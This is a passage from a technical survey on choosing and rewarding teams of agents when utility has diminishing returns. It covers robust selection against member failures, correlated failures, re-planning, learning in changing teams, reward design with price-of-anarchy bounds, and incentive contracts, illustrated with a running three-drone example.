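2. Cap each scenario's utility at c and average the capped utilities. The average is submodular, and it equals c only if every scenario reaches the target.
3. Add agents greedily by their marginal value to this average until it reaches c.
4. If this took too many agents, lower the target. Otherwise raise it, and repeat until the range of possible targets is small enough.

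For two drones and one loss, there are three scenarios: A fails, B fails or C fails. With c = 3, A alone produces 0 if it fails and 4 in the other two scenarios. The cap reduces each 4 to 3, so A averages 2. B also averages 2, and C averages 1.33. If the method breaks the tie by taking A, adding C would raise the average to 2.67, while adding B raises it to 3, so A and B reach the target. With c = 4, the method needs all three drones rather than two, so it settles on A and B.

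Because of the cap, improving a scenario beyond the target adds no value, so the method focuses on scenarios still below it. The same steps can also solve the reverse problem of finding how many agents are needed to keep a given utility after a loss.

SATURATE is guaranteed to do at least as well in the worst scenario as the best team of k members, but it may need more than k members. If utilities are whole numbers, it needs at most 1 + ln(M) times k members, where M is the largest total utility that any one candidate produces alone, summed over the scenarios. For the drones, M is 8 and the factor is about 3, so the guarantee is useless for a team of two. Krause and colleagues kept to k members in their experiments and still got good results.

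In one experiment, researchers used 50 years of data to choose sites for rain sensors from 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest, aiming to make the least certain prediction as accurate as possible. SATURATE did far better than greedy selection. With 30 or more sensors, it also beat simulated annealing, a method of gradual random improvement that needed tuning and took five to ten times as long on the larger problems. Planning for the worst location only slightly reduced average accuracy across locations. The scenarios in this experiment were locations rather than failures, but in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security* the same researchers extend the method to sensors that fail by accident or manipulation.

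The main difficulty is the number of scenarios, which is 161,700 when any three of 100 candidates can fail. The method is more practical if the designer can list a few likely failures.

### Backing up the most important members

Orlin and colleagues found the first efficient methods that choose at most k members and guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible utility after the worst loss. Their simplest method for one loss picks the candidate with the highest individual value, then fills the other places greedily as if that first member did not exist. With the drones, it picks A, ignores A's sites, and adds B because 3 is more than 2.

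For large teams, this method guarantees about 39 percent of the best possible utility after the loss. The guarantee rises to 50 percent if the method stops ignoring the first member once losing another member would reduce utility more. A version that protects the first two picks in turn guarantees 55 percent, and slower methods come close to 63 percent. No efficient method can guarantee more than that, and the same limit applies when no members are lost.

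Orlin and colleagues show how many members need a backup when candidates have exact copies. If the designer picks half the team greedily and duplicates every pick, no single loss lowers the utility, but the guarantee is only 39 percent because half the places go to copies. Duplicating only the first pick guarantees 50 percent, and duplicating the first two guarantees close to 63 percent for large teams.

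Two backups are enough because greedy selection picks the most valuable members first. Each of the first three picks added at least as much utility as the team would lose with any later member, so losing a later member reduces the utility by at most a third. If the loss is close to a third, most of the utility came from the first few picks, and greedy selection is then closer to the best team than the usual guarantee implies.

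This also gives a quick check on an ordinary greedy team. If the team is large and the member whose loss would do the most damage was picked third or later, the team already has the 63 percent guarantee for a single loss and needs no change.

To prepare for more losses, the method can make fewer copies of members picked later. For four losses, it makes four copies of each of the first two picks, two of each of the next four, and one of each of the two after that. This takes 18 copies, compared with 32 if all eight members had four.

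Most candidates have no exact copies, so the designer needs other members who can do much of the same work. PRO, a method from Bogunovic and colleagues, builds several small groups. It selects each group greedily from the remaining candidates, ignoring the groups already chosen, so each group covers the most important work again. For four losses, a simple version builds four groups of one, two groups of two and one group of four. It then fills the remaining places greedily, again ignoring the first 12 members.

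The proof uses larger groups, so that some group of each size always keeps most of its members. PRO guarantees the same 39 percent as the simple method of Orlin and colleagues, but its guarantee holds for many more losses. Both results are about very large teams. Even for two losses, PRO's theorem requires a team of more than 4,000, so a designer with 20 agents should evaluate the losses directly.

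Bogunovic and colleagues tested the simple version on a Facebook network of 4,039 users and 88,234 links, choosing people who would pass a message to all their contacts. Greedy selection reached the most people when everyone chosen took part, but PRO's selection reached more after the worst possible loss of seven people. On a collection of 10,000 small images, greedy selection did slightly better than PRO even after the losses, because the utility was spread more evenly over the images it picked.

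An exact search found the worst losses in small problems. In larger ones, a shortcut removed members one at a time, each time taking the one whose loss hurt most. The shortcut worked about as well on the study's data, but it can miss a pair of exact copies.

Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization*, give a simpler method for any number of losses. It takes the r candidates with the highest individual values and fills the remaining k − r places greedily while ignoring them. If the losses hit only the first group, the second is intact. Each loss in the second group instead spares a member of the first group who is worth at least as much alone. How much that survivor adds to the others depends on the curvature κ, and the method guarantees at least

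max(1 − κ, 1/(r + 1)) · (1/κ)(1 − e^(−κ))

of the best possible utility after the losses. This is 73 percent for κ = 0.2 and 39 percent for κ = 0.5, however many losses there are. For κ = 1, it is 32 percent for one loss and 13 percent for four.

| Method | Team size | Number of losses | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATURATE | Can exceed k | Any, but slow for many | 1 |
| Orlin and colleagues, fast method | k | Far below √k | 0.39 |
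| PRO | k | Far below k | 0.39 |
| Tzoumas and colleagues | k | Any | 0.73 for κ = 0.2, 0.39 for κ = 0.5 |

### Random failures

If the designer knows how likely failures are, it may be better to maximize the average utility after failures than the worst-case utility. Suppose each drone fails independently with probability 0.1. A and C watch 5.4 sites on average, and A and B watch 4.68. A and B have the higher average only if each drone fails with probability above 0.5.

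The choice can change if the team has to watch at least three sites. A and B do so unless both fail, so their chance of meeting the minimum is 99 percent. A and C meet it only if A works, so their chance is 90 percent.

The average utility that survives failures is easier to maximize than the worst case. For any fixed pattern of failures, the surviving utility is a submodular function of the chosen team, and so is its average over all patterns. Greedy selection by this average therefore keeps its usual 63 percent guarantee, even if failures are correlated, as long as the choice of team doesn't affect who fails.

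Each additional independent backup adds much less than the one before. If each detector has a 0.9 probability of detecting an event, two detectors have a 0.99 probability of detecting it between them, and three have a 0.999 probability, so the third adds only 0.009. When one of the three fails, the marginal value of each remaining detector rises tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.09.

### Failures with a common cause

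These figures assume that the detectors fail independently. Copies of one system often share a design flaw, a power supply or a software update, so a single problem can stop all of them. The table shows two versions of a case in which such a common failure happens 5 percent of the time. In the first, the common failure comes on top of the detectors' own misses. In the second, each detector still detects 90 percent of events overall, but the common failure causes half of its misses.

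| Detectors | Independent | Extra common failure | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9405 | 0.9474 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.9491 | 0.9499 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding more copies cannot raise the share of events noticed above 95 percent. The last column shows the more realistic danger, because a designer who tests one detector would measure 0.9 and could not tell how many of its misses the other detectors share. The independent formula then predicts that three detectors miss one event in 1,000, when they actually miss about 50 in 1,000.

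Adding a different system can help much more than adding another copy. Suppose the designer pairs one of these detectors with a weaker one that detects only 60 percent of events, but whose misses are unrelated to the first detector's. Together they detect 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96 percent of events, more than any number of copies of the better detector. In this example, a pair with unrelated misses outperforms the copies as long as the second detector detects more than half of all events.

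Testing two copies on the same events reveals shared failures. Out of 1,000 events, two independent detectors would both miss about 10, while the two in the last column would both miss about 53. The same comparison works for language models, whose errors are often correlated.

Common causes of failure also change the robust problem. Suppose 12 agents run on three cloud providers, four on each. A method that protects against any four losses has to consider 495 groups, most of which would rarely fail together. SATURATE can instead use three scenarios, one for each provider's outage. This is faster, and it directly rewards spreading important work across providers.

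### When members leave during a task

If the survivors can re-plan, part of the protection can come from new plans instead of duplicated work. *Decentralized Planning for Non-Dedicated Agent Teams with Submodular Rewards in Uncertain Environments* (Agrawal, Varakantham and Yeoh, 2018) studies teams whose members may leave partway through for a more urgent job or because of damage. In one example, security teams patrol train stations, and each patrol at a station has a fixed, independent probability of noticing an attack.

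The simplest response is to let the survivors carry on with their old plans, but this performed poorly in the experiments because an important station could stay unguarded after its patrol left. Rerunning greedy assignment for the remaining agents and time gave much better results. It guarantees at least half the best possible utility from the departure onwards. This guarantee does not cover the whole run, because the original plan was made on the assumption that everyone would stay to the end.

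But re-planning was slow, taking between 15 and 1,700 seconds each time. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this delay by preparing several joint plans in advance, each with the agents choosing in a different random order. In greedy assignment, an agent's plan depends only on the agents that chose before it. If the last agent in an order leaves, the others already have the plans they would have made without it. So when an agent leaves, the team switches to a prepared plan in which that agent chose last or nearly last.

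This takes milliseconds and performed almost as well as full re-planning in tests with up to 40 agents. In patrol problems with many agents and few stations, full re-planning reached up to 99 percent of an upper limit on the best possible utility. In a problem with sensors that track moving targets, the prepared plans reached only 55 to 73 percent of the limit. The plans may be closer to the best possible utility than these percentages show, because the limit may be higher than any plan can reach.

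### Learning as members come and go

In *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Ballotta and colleagues (2026) consider teams that agents can join as well as leave. Their method, SubMAPL, gives each agent a table with a score for every action in every situation it can observe. The higher an action's score, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

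During training, every agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The method then calculates the marginal value of each action an agent could have taken, given what the others chose, and adds a small multiple of it to that action's score. When the team changes, agents that stay keep their tables, those that leave drop out of the calculation, and newcomers start with their own tables.

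The earlier example in which drone B can stay or move shows how this works. While A is present, staying adds 1 and moving adds 2. Suppose B starts with scores of 0 and, at each update, adds half of each action's marginal value to that action's score. After one update, the scores are 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving, so B moves with a probability of 62 percent. Now A leaves, while B's observation stays the same. Staying now adds 3 and moving still adds 2, so the next update brings both scores to 2 and makes the probabilities equal. After another update, B prefers to stay. B adapts to A's departure without resetting its scores, but the scores from before the departure slow the change.

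Marginal values are the right signal because, when an agent becomes slightly more likely to take an action, the team's expected utility changes in proportion to that action's average marginal value. Each calculated marginal value is an unbiased estimate of this average. Liu and colleagues had already proved this in their May 2026 paper, but the guarantees there apply to an idealized version of the learning method. The guarantees in the August paper apply to the updates the agents actually make.

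Its theorem assumes that the team's utility is monotone and submodular at every step, and that no marginal value exceeds a limit B. Arrivals and departures must also be independent of the agents' policies and of how the environment changes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover robots that drop out because they chose to drive until their batteries ran out, or agents that leave because of what a teammate did.

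Let J be the expected total utility that the method achieves over T steps, and J* the most that any policies of the same kind could achieve. Then

J ≥ ½J* − C − ½Δ.

The method therefore achieves at least half the best total utility, minus two error terms. The first, C, measures how far the agents lag behind the best actions at each step:

C = (D + V)/(2η) + ηTNB²/4.

D is the initial distance between the agents' probabilities and the best choices, and V measures how much later changes increase that distance. N is the largest number of agents active at once, and η is the multiple used in the updates. A small η slows learning, and a large one makes the agents overreact to random results. With the best η, C equals B√(TN(D + V)/2).

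If D and V stay fixed, the average error per step halves when the run is four times as long. But V usually grows when the team changes. A newcomer that starts with equal probabilities for five actions can add about 1.6 to V, and more if its arrival changes what the others should do. With constant turnover, V can grow in proportion to T, so the average error may not shrink as the run gets longer.

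The second term, Δ, allows for planning ahead. SubMAPL maximizes utility one step at a time, which can be much worse than accepting a low utility now to reach a better position later. The theorem puts no limit on Δ. For some tasks, such as covering a fixed map where each site counts only once, Liu and colleagues prove a bound without it:

J ≥ ⅓J* − ⅔C.

This bound requires that earlier actions don't affect which actions are available later or what those actions cover. It can fail for robots whose next view depends on where they have already moved.

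The simulations used five such robots to explore a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each robot moved at most one cell per step and observed the nine cells around it. The robots trained as a fixed team of five. In the main test, three were unavailable from step 700 to step 1,299 of a 2,000-step run. The researchers scored each method by its average coverage over the whole run, where 1 would mean full coverage from the start.

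| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SubMAPL | 0.963 |
| MA-SPL, which keeps learning during the test | 0.924 |
| Centralized greedy assignment at each step | 0.880 |
| MA-OSEA, which also keeps learning | 0.816 |
| REINFORCE, trained on the shared team reward | 0.454 |

We can learn little from this test about how well the team copes with losing robots, because a score of 0.963 is possible only if the robots had covered at least 89 percent of the map, by weight, before any of them left.

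In a second, harder test, one robot was always active, while each of the other four was present only during a random period. SubMAPL reached 95 percent coverage after 580 steps on average, compared with 904 for MA-SPL, and the greedy method covered only 71 percent by the end. The comparison used just five random schedules, but SubMAPL's lead over MA-SPL in average coverage was statistically significant.

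SubMAPL's robots did not update their tables in either test. The results therefore show that policies learned in a full team can still work well when members are missing, but not how well the method learns while the team is changing.

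## Setting rewards so that individual choices serve the team

When agents choose their own actions, the designer can steer them only through their rewards. A common choice is to reward each agent with its marginal contribution, which is the team utility minus what it would be without that agent. Any change of action that raises an agent's own reward then raises the team utility by the same amount. If the utility is monotone and submodular, the team achieves at least half of the best possible utility once no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Other rewards raise this guarantee to 63 percent for coverage problems, but under them an agent may gain by leaving the best plan.

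The rewards can be real payments or numbers that a program learns to increase. Either way, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a plan in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. An equilibrium is pure if every agent settles on one action instead of choosing at random. The price of anarchy is the team utility at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable team utility, so 1 is ideal.

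### Four rewards for the same work

With all three drones flying, the team utility is 6. The table shows what each drone would receive under four common rewards.

| Reward | A, B, C receive | Total | Pure equilibrium exists | An agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team utility | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | Always | The team's result |
| Marginal contribution | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | Always | The result with and without itself |
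| Equal share of each site | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | If agents at a site are interchangeable | Each site's value and number of agents |
| Shapley share | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | Always | The value of every smaller team |

The marginal contributions are the drones' leave-one-out values. They add up to only half of what the team produces, because two drones watch each of sites 3, 4 and 5 and neither gets credit for them. Under submodularity, these rewards never total more than the team produces, but the two keyholders would each receive 1 for opening a lock worth 1. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, point out that the marginal contribution is the same as the "wonderful life utility" that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed for teams of learning agents. For coverage, an agent can compute its marginal contribution locally, since it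 only has to know which of its sites nobody else is watching.

An equal share divides a site's value equally among the agents there. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) considers all rewards that depend only on a site's value and the number of agents there. The equal share is the only one of these that always adds up to the team utility. If the agents are interchangeable, they play a congestion game, in which the payoff from each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has a pure equilibrium.

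This can fail when agents have different abilities. Suppose a strong detector notices 90 percent of events and a weak one 10 percent, and each can go to either of two sites worth 1. Together at one site they detect 91 percent, so each receives 0.455. Alone at a site, the strong detector would receive 0.9 and the weak one only 0.1, so the strong one always moves away, the weak one always follows, and they never settle.

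With Shapley shares, the strong detector would receive 0.855 at a shared site and the weak one 0.055, so both prefer to be alone, which is also better for the team. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1989 that an agent's Shapley value is always the change in a single function of the team when that agent joins. This guarantees a pure equilibrium, because any agent that raises its own share also raises that function. The drawback is that an exact Shapley share for ten agents requires the values of up to 1,024 teams, although averaging over a random sample of joining orders gives an estimate.

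### When selfish improvements help the team

Write Uᵢ for agent i's reward. The marginal contribution is

Uᵢ = f(the whole plan) − f(the plan without i's action).

If only agent i changes its action, the last term stays the same, so the agent's reward and the team utility change by the same amount. For example, when A is watching sites 1 to 4 and C is away, drone B receives 1 for staying on sites 3 to 5 and 2 for moving to sites 5 and 6. If it moves, its reward rises by 1 and the team utility rises from 5 to 6.

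A game is a potential game if a single function tracks how much each agent gains by changing its own action. Here that function is the team utility. If agents take turns improving their rewards, the team utility rises each time. There are finitely many plans, so the process must stop, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium. The best plan is always an equilibrium, because no change can improve on it.

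Taking turns matters because moves that would each raise the team's utility can lower it when made at the same time. Suppose two agents each watch a different site worth 0.6, and both notice an empty site worth 1. The utility rises from 1.2 to 1.6 if only one agent moves there, but falls to 1 if both do.

Giving every agent the whole team utility as its reward creates the same equilibria as giving each agent its marginal contribution, because the two rewards differ only by an amount the agent can't influence. But the marginal contribution is usually a clearer signal for learning, because the whole utility also rises and falls with what teammates do elsewhere.

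When agents at the same site split its value equally, an agent can increase its own reward while lowering the team's utility. Suppose one agent watches a site worth 1 and another watches a site worth 0.4. If the second agent moves to the first site, it receives 0.5 instead of 0.4, but the team's utility falls from 1.4 to 1.

The argument about marginal contributions does not require submodularity, but without submodularity the agents can stop at a very bad plan. If both keyholders are idle, neither can open the lock alone, so doing nothing is an equilibrium worth 0, while the best plan is worth 1.

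### Vetta's bound

Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that diminishing returns rule out such a collapse in what he called valid utility games. In these games, the team utility must be monotone and submodular, with f(∅) = 0. Each agent's reward must be at least its marginal contribution, and the rewards together must not exceed the team utility.

Marginal contributions and Shapley shares satisfy these conditions, as do equal shares among interchangeable agents. A Shapley share averages an agent's marginal contributions to the full team and to smaller teams within it. Because the agent adds at least as much to a smaller team, its Shapley share is at least its marginal contribution to the full team.

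Let E be an equilibrium and O the best plan. Agent i's action is eᵢ in the equilibrium and oᵢ in the best plan, and E₋ᵢ is the equilibrium without agent i's action. The proof, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, condenses into a few lines, runs as follows:

f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ E) ≤ f(E) + Σᵢ f(oᵢ | E₋ᵢ) ≤ f(E) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, E₋ᵢ) ≤ f(E) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(E) ≤ 2f(E).

The first two inequalities follow from monotonicity and submodularity, as in the proof for greedy assignment. The third holds because an agent that switched to oᵢ would receive at least its marginal contribution, and the fourth because no agent in an equilibrium can gain by switching. The last holds because the rewards at E add up to at most f(E).

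So every equilibrium achieves at least half the team utility of the best plan, the same fraction that greedy assignment guarantees. The bound also holds when each agent's reward is the whole team utility, because the equilibria are the same as when each agent's reward is its marginal contribution.

Roughgarden shows that the bound holds beyond pure equilibria. It also covers agents that choose at random, and agents that never settle but have no regret in the long run, meaning that no single fixed action would have earned the agent noticeably more on average. The proof extends to these cases because it uses the equilibrium condition only once, to compare each agent's action with its action in the best plan. The extension is useful because some valid utility games have no pure equilibrium.

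Private information can weaken the guarantee. *The power of mediators* (2025) studies agents who each know something that the others don't. The guarantee remains one half for many kinds of equilibrium if these pieces of information are independent, but it can fall to the order of 1/√n for n agents if they are correlated.

### A team stuck at half

The two-site example that limits greedy assignment also shows that marginal-contribution rewards can't guarantee more than half of the best possible team utility. Agent 1 can watch site a or site b, each worth 1, and agent 2 can watch site a or stay idle.

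Suppose agent 1 watches site a and agent 2 is idle. Agent 1 receives 1 and would also receive 1 at site b. Agent 2 receives 0 and would add nothing at site a. Neither can gain by changing its action, so this is an equilibrium worth 1. The best plan, with agent 1 at site b and agent 2 at site a, is worth 2.

An equal share would solve this problem. Agent 2 would join agent 1 at site a for a reward of 0.5, and agent 1 would then move to b, where it would receive 1. But equal shares can also work badly, because they attract agents to sites that others already cover. Seaton and Brown's *All Stable Equilibria Have Improved Performance Guarantees in Submodular Maximization* gives an example in which n agents can all watch a central site worth 1, and each can instead watch a site of its own worth 1/n. If they all watch the central site, each receives 1/n and would gain nothing by leaving. The team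 then produces 1, when it could produce 2 − 1/n. For ten agents, that is 53 percent of the best utility.

### Rewards designed for a better worst case

If an agent gets nothing for joining an occupied site, it has no reason to push out an occupant who could be more useful elsewhere, but if it gets a full equal share, it is too willing to crowd in. Martin Gairing found in 2009 how to balance these problems for coverage. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) lists the fraction of a site's value that each agent there should receive if up to ten agents can share it.

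| Agents at the site | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.065 |

Let s(j) be the fraction that each of j agents receives, and let k be the largest number of agents that can share a site. If s(j) never rises as j grows, the worst equilibrium is guaranteed to reach

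1/(1 + χ)

of the best utility, where χ is the largest of the numbers j·s(j) − s(j+1), for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k − 1)·s(k). For marginal contributions, s(1) − s(2) = 1, which gives one half. Gairing's rule makes all of these numbers equal. For large k they are 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58, and the guarantee is 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent. This matches the limit for efficient algorithms from the section on dividing the work, although each agent only needs to know the sites it can watch and how many agents are at each.

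With these rewards, however, the best plan may no longer be an equilibrium. In the earlier example with sites worth 1 and 0.4, the second agent still abandons its own site, because it receives 0.418 at the shared one. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that rewards using only this local information cannot avoid some such loss. Any rule that guarantees 63 percent of the best plan's value at the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than 63 percent at the best one. A rule that keeps the best plan stable, as marginal contributions do, can guarantee no more than 50 percent at the worst.

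One compromise is to give two agents at a site a third of its value each, and to give three or more agents nothing. The formulas then give guarantees of 60 percent at the worst equilibrium and 75 percent at the best. Equal shares are a poor choice by this standard because both guarantees approach 50 percent for large teams.

Agents can escape the trade-off if they have more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a version in which each agent watches one site and looks for the most valuable unwatched site that it could either take itself or free another agent to take, by replacing that agent directly or through a chain of moves. If the agent could take that site itself, its reward is its marginal contribution. Otherwise, Gairing's rule sets its reward. This guarantees at least 63 percent of the best plan's value at the worst equilibrium and makes the best plan an equilibrium too.

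Under Gairing's rule, the rewards also no longer add up exactly to the team's output. With all three drones flying, A would receive about 2.84, B 1.25 and C 1.42, a total of 5.51 for an output of 6.

Paccagnan and Marden extend the approach to other utilities that are sums over sites. In earlier work with Chandan, they had shown how to compute the best rule with a linear program, a standard type of optimization that computers solve quickly. They tested the rule on 100,000 random problems with ten agents, searching each problem for its worst equilibrium. Each agent had two possible targets and succeeded at a target with probability 0.8.

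| Reward | Guaranteed fraction | Worst result found |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Computed rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The computed rule also did better than the others over most of the range of results, although the linear program optimizes only the worst case. In a larger simulation, 100 network stations chose which of 1,000 data items to store. Gairing's rule satisfied more requests than equal shares did, both on average and in the worst cases. In one setting that the researchers examined closely, the stations stopped changing their choices after at most 11 rounds, with each station getting a turn in every round.

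The ranking of rewards changes when agents complement each other. Paccagnan and Marden show that no rule of this kind beats equal shares when the value of a site grows faster than the number of agents there. Even equal shares guarantee little. If a site with j agents is worth j², the guarantee for ten agents is only 10 percent.

### How stable the worst equilibria are

Both agents in the half-optimal example are indifferent between their current action and their action in the best plan. Vetta's proof shows that this must be so. Add up what the agents would lose if each switched alone to its action in the best plan, and call the total m times f(E). The fourth inequality in the proof then has that much room to spare, so

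f(E) ≥ f(O)/(2 − m).

If the equilibrium reaches exactly half of the optimal team utility, no agent would lose anything by switching. If the agents' losses from switching would add up to half of the team utility at equilibrium, the equilibrium reaches at least two thirds of the optimum.

Seaton and Brown prove a similar relation for teams in which k agents can't observe the others and act as if they were alone. With marginal-contribution rewards, the guarantee falls to 1/(1 + k) for k of at least 1. In their example, three such agents and a normal one can all watch a central site worth 1, and each of the three can instead watch its own site worth 0.95. All four choose the central site and produce 1, while the best plan is worth 3.85. By its own calculation, each of the three would lose only 0.05 by moving. According to *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021),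 arbitrarily small changes to worst-case problems of this type can make their equilibria optimal. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, find the same indifference between choices in congestion games where agents face costs and tolls.

Piliouras and colleagues argue that the worst-case analysis is misleading because it relies on equilibria that learning agents would leave. They study standard congestion games in which the worst equilibrium costs 2.5 times as much as the best plan. They prove that, for a wide class of gradual learning methods, agents that start from a random point have zero probability of reaching that equilibrium.

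For valid utility games, by contrast, they don't show that the worst pure equilibria are unstable in general. They prove, for all potential games and therefore for marginal-contribution rewards, that equilibria with random choices are typically unstable. They also show that agents can have no regret while all of them always choose actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. This doesn't contradict Roughgarden, because the average utility is still at least half of the best, but it makes having no regret weak evidence of sensible behaviour.

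In the half-optimal example, suppose agent 1 chooses b with probability x and agent 2 chooses a with probability y. The expected utility is then 1 + xy. When x and y are both above zero, each agent gains by raising its own probability, so gradual learning leads away from the bad equilibrium and towards the best plan.

Small changes can make the bad equilibrium stable again, but a little experimentation by either agent is still enough to move the team out of it. Suppose site a is worth 1.01 and agent 2 loses 0.01 by going there. Each agent now strictly prefers its current action, and the team stays at about half of the best utility. But agent 1 changes its preference once agent 2 chooses a more than about 1 percent of the time, and agent 2 does the same if agent 1 chooses b that often.

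The instability argument therefore applies mainly to equilibria near one half. A designer should still expect teams to get stuck at better but imperfect plans, where each agent would lose a lot by changing its choice alone.

### An algorithm that leaves bad equilibria

If agents lose little by leaving a bad equilibrium, some randomness in their choices should get them out. Seaton and Brown tested log-linear learning, in which agents choose at random but favour actions with higher rewards. On the worst-case problems with agents that can't observe others, average utility was far above the guarantee.

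In *ABRA*, Singh and Brown (2026) turn this idea into a method with a proven guarantee for two agents. Each agent's reward is its marginal contribution, and the utility is scaled so that the best plan is worth 1. At each step, one randomly selected agent looks at the other's current action. With probability p, it chooses a best reply. Otherwise, it chooses an action whose reward is within β of the best, if there is one.

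If the agents settle on a single plan, that plan is an equilibrium worth more than 1/2 + β. The reason is short. Call the settled actions e₁ and e₂ and the best plan's actions o₁ and o₂. Submodularity and monotonicity imply that

1 = f(o₁, o₂) ≤ f(o₁, e₂) + f(e₁, o₂),

so at least one of the two mixed plans is worth 1/2 or more. Suppose it is the plan with o₁ and e₂. If o₁ were within β of agent 1's best reply to e₂, the agent would sometimes choose it, and the team wouldn't have settled. So the settled plan is worth more than β above the mixed plan, and therefore more than 1/2 + β. (If the agents have settled on one of the best plan's actions, the other's best reply already gives a utility of 1.)

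With a large β, the agents may never settle. They can keep moving within a group of plans, and the guarantee then depends on whether the group includes the best one. For β = 0.1, the guarantees are as follows:

- If the agents settle, the plan is worth more than 0.6.
- If they keep moving among plans that don't include the best one, every plan is worth more than 0.45, and at least one is worth more than 0.6.
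- If the best plan is among those they keep visiting, the others can be worth as little as 0.35.

A high p limits the time spent on the worst plans. In one simulated game, the best plan was worth 1 and a bad equilibrium was worth 0.51. With almost no randomness, the agents could get stuck there. With β = 0.1 they always reached the best plan and stayed with it, but much larger values of β lowered the average again. In another game with β = 0.2, the agents could still settle at an equilibrium worth 0.71, because either agent would lose at least 0.21 by moving. Singh and Brown leave teams of more than two agents to future work.

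### Redundant agents learn nothing

A reward of zero is accurate for an agent that adds nothing, but it can be useless for learning. While A and C are flying, drone B adds 0 whether it stays on sites 3 to 5 or moves to sites 5 and 6. A method like SubMAPL from the previous section adds marginal values to each action's score, so B's scores never change.

This causes no loss until A fails. Staying then adds 2 and moving adds 0, but B has not learned to prefer either and may be in the wrong place. Rewarding B with the whole team utility wouldn't help, because B would have received 6 for either action during training.

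One remedy is to leave out teammates at random during training. If A and C are each absent 10 percent of the time, independently, staying adds 0.3 on average and moving adds 0.2. B then learns to stay, although the difference is small enough that it takes many trials to detect. An equal share gives B a stronger signal even in the full team, with 1.5 for staying and 1 for moving. However, it also rewards agents for duplicating work when they could do something more useful.

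Zero rewards are most common in teams with deliberate backups, because an agent with an exact copy on the team has a marginal contribution of 0. How a redundant agent behaves when effort lowers its own payoff is a separate problem.

### Agents that copy themselves

If an outside supplier can enter the same agent under several names, the designer has to consider what the copies would earn. Under Shapley shares, an agent can gain by posing as two, and Han and colleagues prove that it never loses by doing so if the utility is submodular.

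In their example, an agent on a team of three adds 3 alone, 2 on average when one other agent is present, and 1 when both are. Its Shapley share is the average of these, which is 2. If it enters twice, the two identities together receive

3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 ≈ 2.33.

Of two copies, only the first to join earns anything, and it tends to join early, when marginal values are high. With ten identities, the agent's total reward would be about 2.82, and with more it approaches 3, the agent's value on its own. The team produces no more than before, so the gain comes entirely from the other members.

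Han and colleagues compare this with the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's marginal value over all possible teams of the others, weighting each team equally. One copy leaves the agent's total reward unchanged, and further copies reduce it, to 75 percent of the original with three identities and half with four. But Banzhaf values need not add up to the team utility. When a fourth drone, D, copies A, the two receive 1.5 each, the same total of 3 that A had alone, and all four drones together receive 5.5 of the team utility of 6.

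Rewarding agents by marginal contribution protects best against an agent entering under several names, because an exact copy reduces the reward of both identities to zero. Rewarding every identity with the whole team utility gives no protection, since each new name receives the full amount. Gairing's rule falls in between. If A entered twice, its total would drop from 2.84 to 2.69, because it would share sites 1 and 2 with itself. If B entered twice, its total would rise from 1.25 to 1.52, because it already shares every site it watches.

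## Predicting effort and deference when a teammate leaves

If a team's utility is submodular, an agent's marginal value rises or stays the same when a teammate leaves and the others keep their actions. An agent that works for a share of the team's reward will then be willing to work for a smaller share. An agent that can act alone or first ask a human for approval may also become more or less likely to ask, depending on the kind of overlap.

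### Effort for a share of the reward

In the previous section, agents gave up nothing by acting and only had to choose which action to take. An agent that loses something by working, such as a person who gives up time or a program that is penalized for computation, also has to decide whether to work at all.

In economics, the principal is whoever owns the project and pays the agents. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) studies a principal who must motivate a whole team. The principal can't see who works, only whether the project succeeds, so payments can depend only on success or failure.

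Suppose success is worth 1, and let f(S) be the probability of success when the agents in S work. Agent i receives a share αᵢ of the value if the project succeeds, and working costs it cᵢ either way. If R is the set of other agents who work, agent i can expect αᵢ f(R+i) − cᵢ if it works and αᵢ f(R) if it doesn't. So it works only if

αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / f(i | R).

The share an agent needs is its cost divided by its marginal value. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on this condition.

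In an invented example, a team of two agents succeeds if either agent succeeds. An agent that works succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and its effort costs it 0.05. An agent working alone raises the team's probability of success by 0.5, so it needs a 0.05/0.5 = 10 percent share of the reward to be willing to work. If both work, the team's probability of success is 0.75, so each adds only 0.25 and needs 20 percent.

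| | One agent works | Both agents work |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Share each worker needs | 10% | 20% |
| Principal's earnings | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Each worker's earnings after its cost | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total welfare | 0.45 | 0.65 |

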